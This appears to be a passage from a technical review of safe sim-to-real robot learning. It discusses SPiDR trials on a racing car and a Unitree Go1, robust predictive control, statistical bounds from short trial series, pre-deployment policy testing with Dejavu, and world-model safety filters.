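The first robot was a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision increased with the car's speed. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed randomly drawn commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where its legs can collide and make it fall. As and colleagues trained all the policies in simulation, with five training runs per setting.

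| | Racing car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the robot | 5 | 10 |
| Cost with plain domain randomisation | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on the robot | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on the robot |
| Cost with SPiDR | Within the limit on the robot | Within the limit on the robot |
| Reward with SPiDR | Higher than with plain domain randomisation | About the same |

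As and colleagues chart the costs and rewards. On the car, plain domain randomisation earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR drove more slowly and stopped in time. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. Repeating the Go1 experiment with PPO as the learning algorithm gave the same result for safety.

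This is good evidence that protecting the constraint makes a constrained learner safer on real hardware. It is also a cleaner comparison than the HalfCheetah experiment, because both learners trained with randomised physics and differed only in the penalty. But both had a cost limit, so the test can't show whether the limit increased the benefit of robustness.

The penalty may have worked partly by slowing the robots down. In a simulated cart-pole task, As and colleagues found that the simulators' predictions generally differed more for stronger actions. A simple penalty on speed might have produced some of the same improvement, but they did not test one.

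As and colleagues tested the baseline that the earlier simulation studies lacked, a learner without the penalty but with a stricter limit. With training limits of 7.5 and 0, the real car incurred less cost but still exceeded its original limit. At 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the training limit, so that result reflects a weakness of the algorithm as well as of the approach. They add that a stricter limit is equivalent to applying the same penalty in every state, including those where the simulators are accurate. In a simulated version of the car task, the learner still exceeded its limit after they widened the randomised range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

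They also tried RAMU, an earlier robust method for safe learning, on the Go1. RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomisation was the main reason it failed.

The largest reservation concerns how the weight $\lambda$ is chosen. As and colleagues advise starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They tried 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the car, and with 45 it met the limit and still reached the goal. Only the first deployment in this process relies on simulation alone, and later ones use up the safety margin that a larger penalty would have left. If the choice of when to stop is based on a few noisy trials, the chosen value may also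 have met the limit by luck, just as the hospital routes with no collisions in 20 trips may have been lucky.

### Other hardware comparisons

Robust model predictive control is a second source of evidence. Its safety margin is often a "tube" around the planned path, and Brunke and colleagues explain that an additional controller keeps the robot inside it.

*Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares a robust predictive controller with a nominal one for collision avoidance on a Neobotix MP-500, a wheeled robot. Over part of the recorded range, the robust controller had fewer and less severe violations. The researchers also counted how often each controller got through corridors of different widths, with five trials each.

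They then compared two nominal controllers, one of which modelled only the geometry of the robot's motion, not its dynamics. That controller's violations were slightly worse at low speed and much worse at high speed. A better nominal model can therefore also reduce violations, and a test at low speed can miss much of the difference.

Low speeds also limited what a test on a seven-joint arm could show in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026). The arm carried 6.8 kilograms of weights around a virtual obstacle in ten trials. A small error in the modelled payload didn't affect performance, but the researchers had imposed stricter speed limits and heavily penalised rapid movements to protect people and equipment. At these speeds, the three methods they compared all kept similar distances from the obstacle. The precautions probably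 removed the conditions in which the methods would have differed.

Realistic error bounds can also be too large for a robust planner to use. *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) estimates errors from measurements on a real Franka arm, then uses them in numerical tests of planners. A planner with a rigid tube, which keeps the same width along the whole path, could not run because the safety margins were too large. This shows that the theoretical weakness of a uniform margin also appears with errors measured on hardware.

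### What a short series of trials can establish

These were research trials rather than routine operation, and their small number restricts what they can show. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials would be less than 5 per cent. For large $n$, the bound is about $3/n$.

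| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ten trials of one Go1 policy without a fall are therefore consistent with a policy that falls in one trial in four. Pooling ten trials from each of five trained policies would lower the bound to 5.8 per cent, but only for their average, and one policy could be much worse. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) reports 300 trials without a constraint violation, along with separate tests on a physical Franka arm. If the 300 trials were independent, they would support a violation rate below about 1 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 208 days of continuous testing at ten minutes per trial.

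A short series of trials is much better at comparing two controllers that differ greatly. Suppose each controller gets five trials, and one fails every time while the other never fails. If the two were equally safe, five failures would all fall on that one controller in only 1 of 252 cases. But if it failed only twice and the other never failed, chance would produce that split in 2 of 9 cases. The large violations under plain domain randomisation are thus credible evidence that SPiDR was safer in those tests, even though the tests can't show that its failure rate is low. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes ten trials per method in which pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path. The paper suggests that the results differed from those in simulation because there were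 so few trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent samples of the conditions in which the robot will work. Fifty runs of one robot on one laboratory floor all have the same floor friction, battery and camera, so they provide little information about how the robot would behave on other floors.

A robot can also meet its limit on average cost and still have rare severe failures, which a short series of trials is likely to miss. If one run in 1,000 ends in a severe failure, a series of 300 trials has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. A limit on peak cost would in principle rule out more of these policies, but researchers would still need many trials to check it. A confidence bound on average cost also requires a known maximum cost per run, since one sufficiently severe accident can outweigh any number of low-cost runs.

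### Testing a new policy before release

A controller in daily use produces far more runs than a laboratory can. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use such runs to test a new policy before it acts. Their method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in simulation and estimates the candidate's real-world cost from runs of the current policy, giving more weight to runs with actions that the candidate would take more often.

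For example, suppose the delivery robot now takes its corner fast on 20 per cent of deliveries and a candidate would do so on 57 per cent. Each fast delivery then counts $0.57/0.20=2.85$ times and each slow one $0.43/0.80\approx0.54$ times. If the real skid rates are 0.12 and 0.02, the weighted average is

$$0.20\times0.12\times2.85+0.80\times0.02\times0.54\approx0.077,$$

which is the candidate's real rate. The robot has learned it without a single run of the candidate. This works only if the current policy sometimes takes the actions that the candidate would take, since a robot that always goes slowly collects no data on going fast.

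Dejavu approves the candidate once an upper confidence bound on its cost falls below the limit. The bound stays valid however often the operator checks it, so the test can stop as soon as it has enough data. Even so, with a 5 per cent chance of error, Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the data implies that the test needs an average of at least 2,160 deliveries in the example. If the current policy already took the corner fast on half of its deliveries, the minimum would be about 860. Smaller changes therefore need fewer deliveries to approve.

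Repeated updates create another risk, because each test has some chance of approving an unsafe policy. The simplest solution is to fix the total chance of error and give half of it to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on, so that the shares never exceed the total. Dejavu uses a more efficient scheme in which, when a test approves a policy, its share passes to later tests.

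Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks with 20 training runs each. They called a policy "safe" if its average cost was within a set limit, which is the only sense of safety tested here. The training simulators were deliberately too optimistic, and the allowed chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was 10 per cent. Dejavu stayed within this allowance and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe but used a penalty tuned to each environment. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved its policy. A learner that updated directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe policies. These results support testing policies before deployment, but they don't show how well this works on a physical robot.

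### When conditions change

Dejavu assumes that the dynamics stay the same, and a failure rate estimated from trials is valid only if they do. If the cleaners change the floor wax after 30,000 successful deliveries, the estimate applies to the old floor. The change may also move the real model out of the uncertainty set.

A monitor can detect some of these changes by comparing predictions with observations. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) do this for a robot with a learned world model. After each step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the camera. It uses past errors to draw a ball around the next prediction, then scores the safety of the worst state in that ball. If the score is too low, a fallback policy takes over. Larger errors produce a larger ball, so the robot becomes more cautious when its model predicts poorly.

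Cao and Bansal first tested their filter on a simulated car that had trained without a slippery zone. In the zone, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Earlier filters reacted too little and let the car hit an obstacle, while the new one detected the prediction errors and steered away in time. They report that it also significantly reduced failures on hardware compared with existing filters.

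One of those earlier filters, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), treats states where an ensemble of networks disagrees strongly as failures and uses a fallback policy trained to avoid them. Seo and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a Franka arm, including in a game of Jenga with a human operator, and report that it detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed safe alternatives. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, however, the disagreement stayed low because the networks were all confidently wrong.

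Observed errors are a better warning in that case, but they arrive only after the robot has made a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits only the share of steps at which the error exceeds the ball's radius. If the target share is 10 per cent and the filter's adaptation rate is 0.05, the theorem allows the share after 100 steps to be 19 percentage points above the target, plus a tolerance from calibration. Those steps could all occur next to an obstacle. The designer sets a maximum radius using earlier runs, and the theorem assumes that new runs resemble them, so its guarantee may not hold after a large change in conditions.

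In both filters, the fallback policy learns inside the same world model as the monitor. An error that hides a hazard from the monitor may therefore hide it from the fallback too. The planner in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies a backup plan before the robot tries anything new. It considers manoeuvres that would reveal an unknown parameter, such as tyre friction. It allows one only if the manoeuvre and the backup plan that follows it both pass a safety check and the expected delay or other loss of performance stays within a set limit. Otherwise the robot continues with its last verified plan.

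As data arrive, the planner narrows the range of possible parameter values, which lets it act less cautiously. Naveed and colleagues demonstrate this with a quadrotor with uncertain air resistance and a racing car with uncertain tyre friction. But they assume that the parameters stay constant during the mission, and the range can only shrink. If it starts to rain after the car has measured friction on a dry track, the new friction may lie outside the range, and the planner would then verify its backup plans using outdated values.
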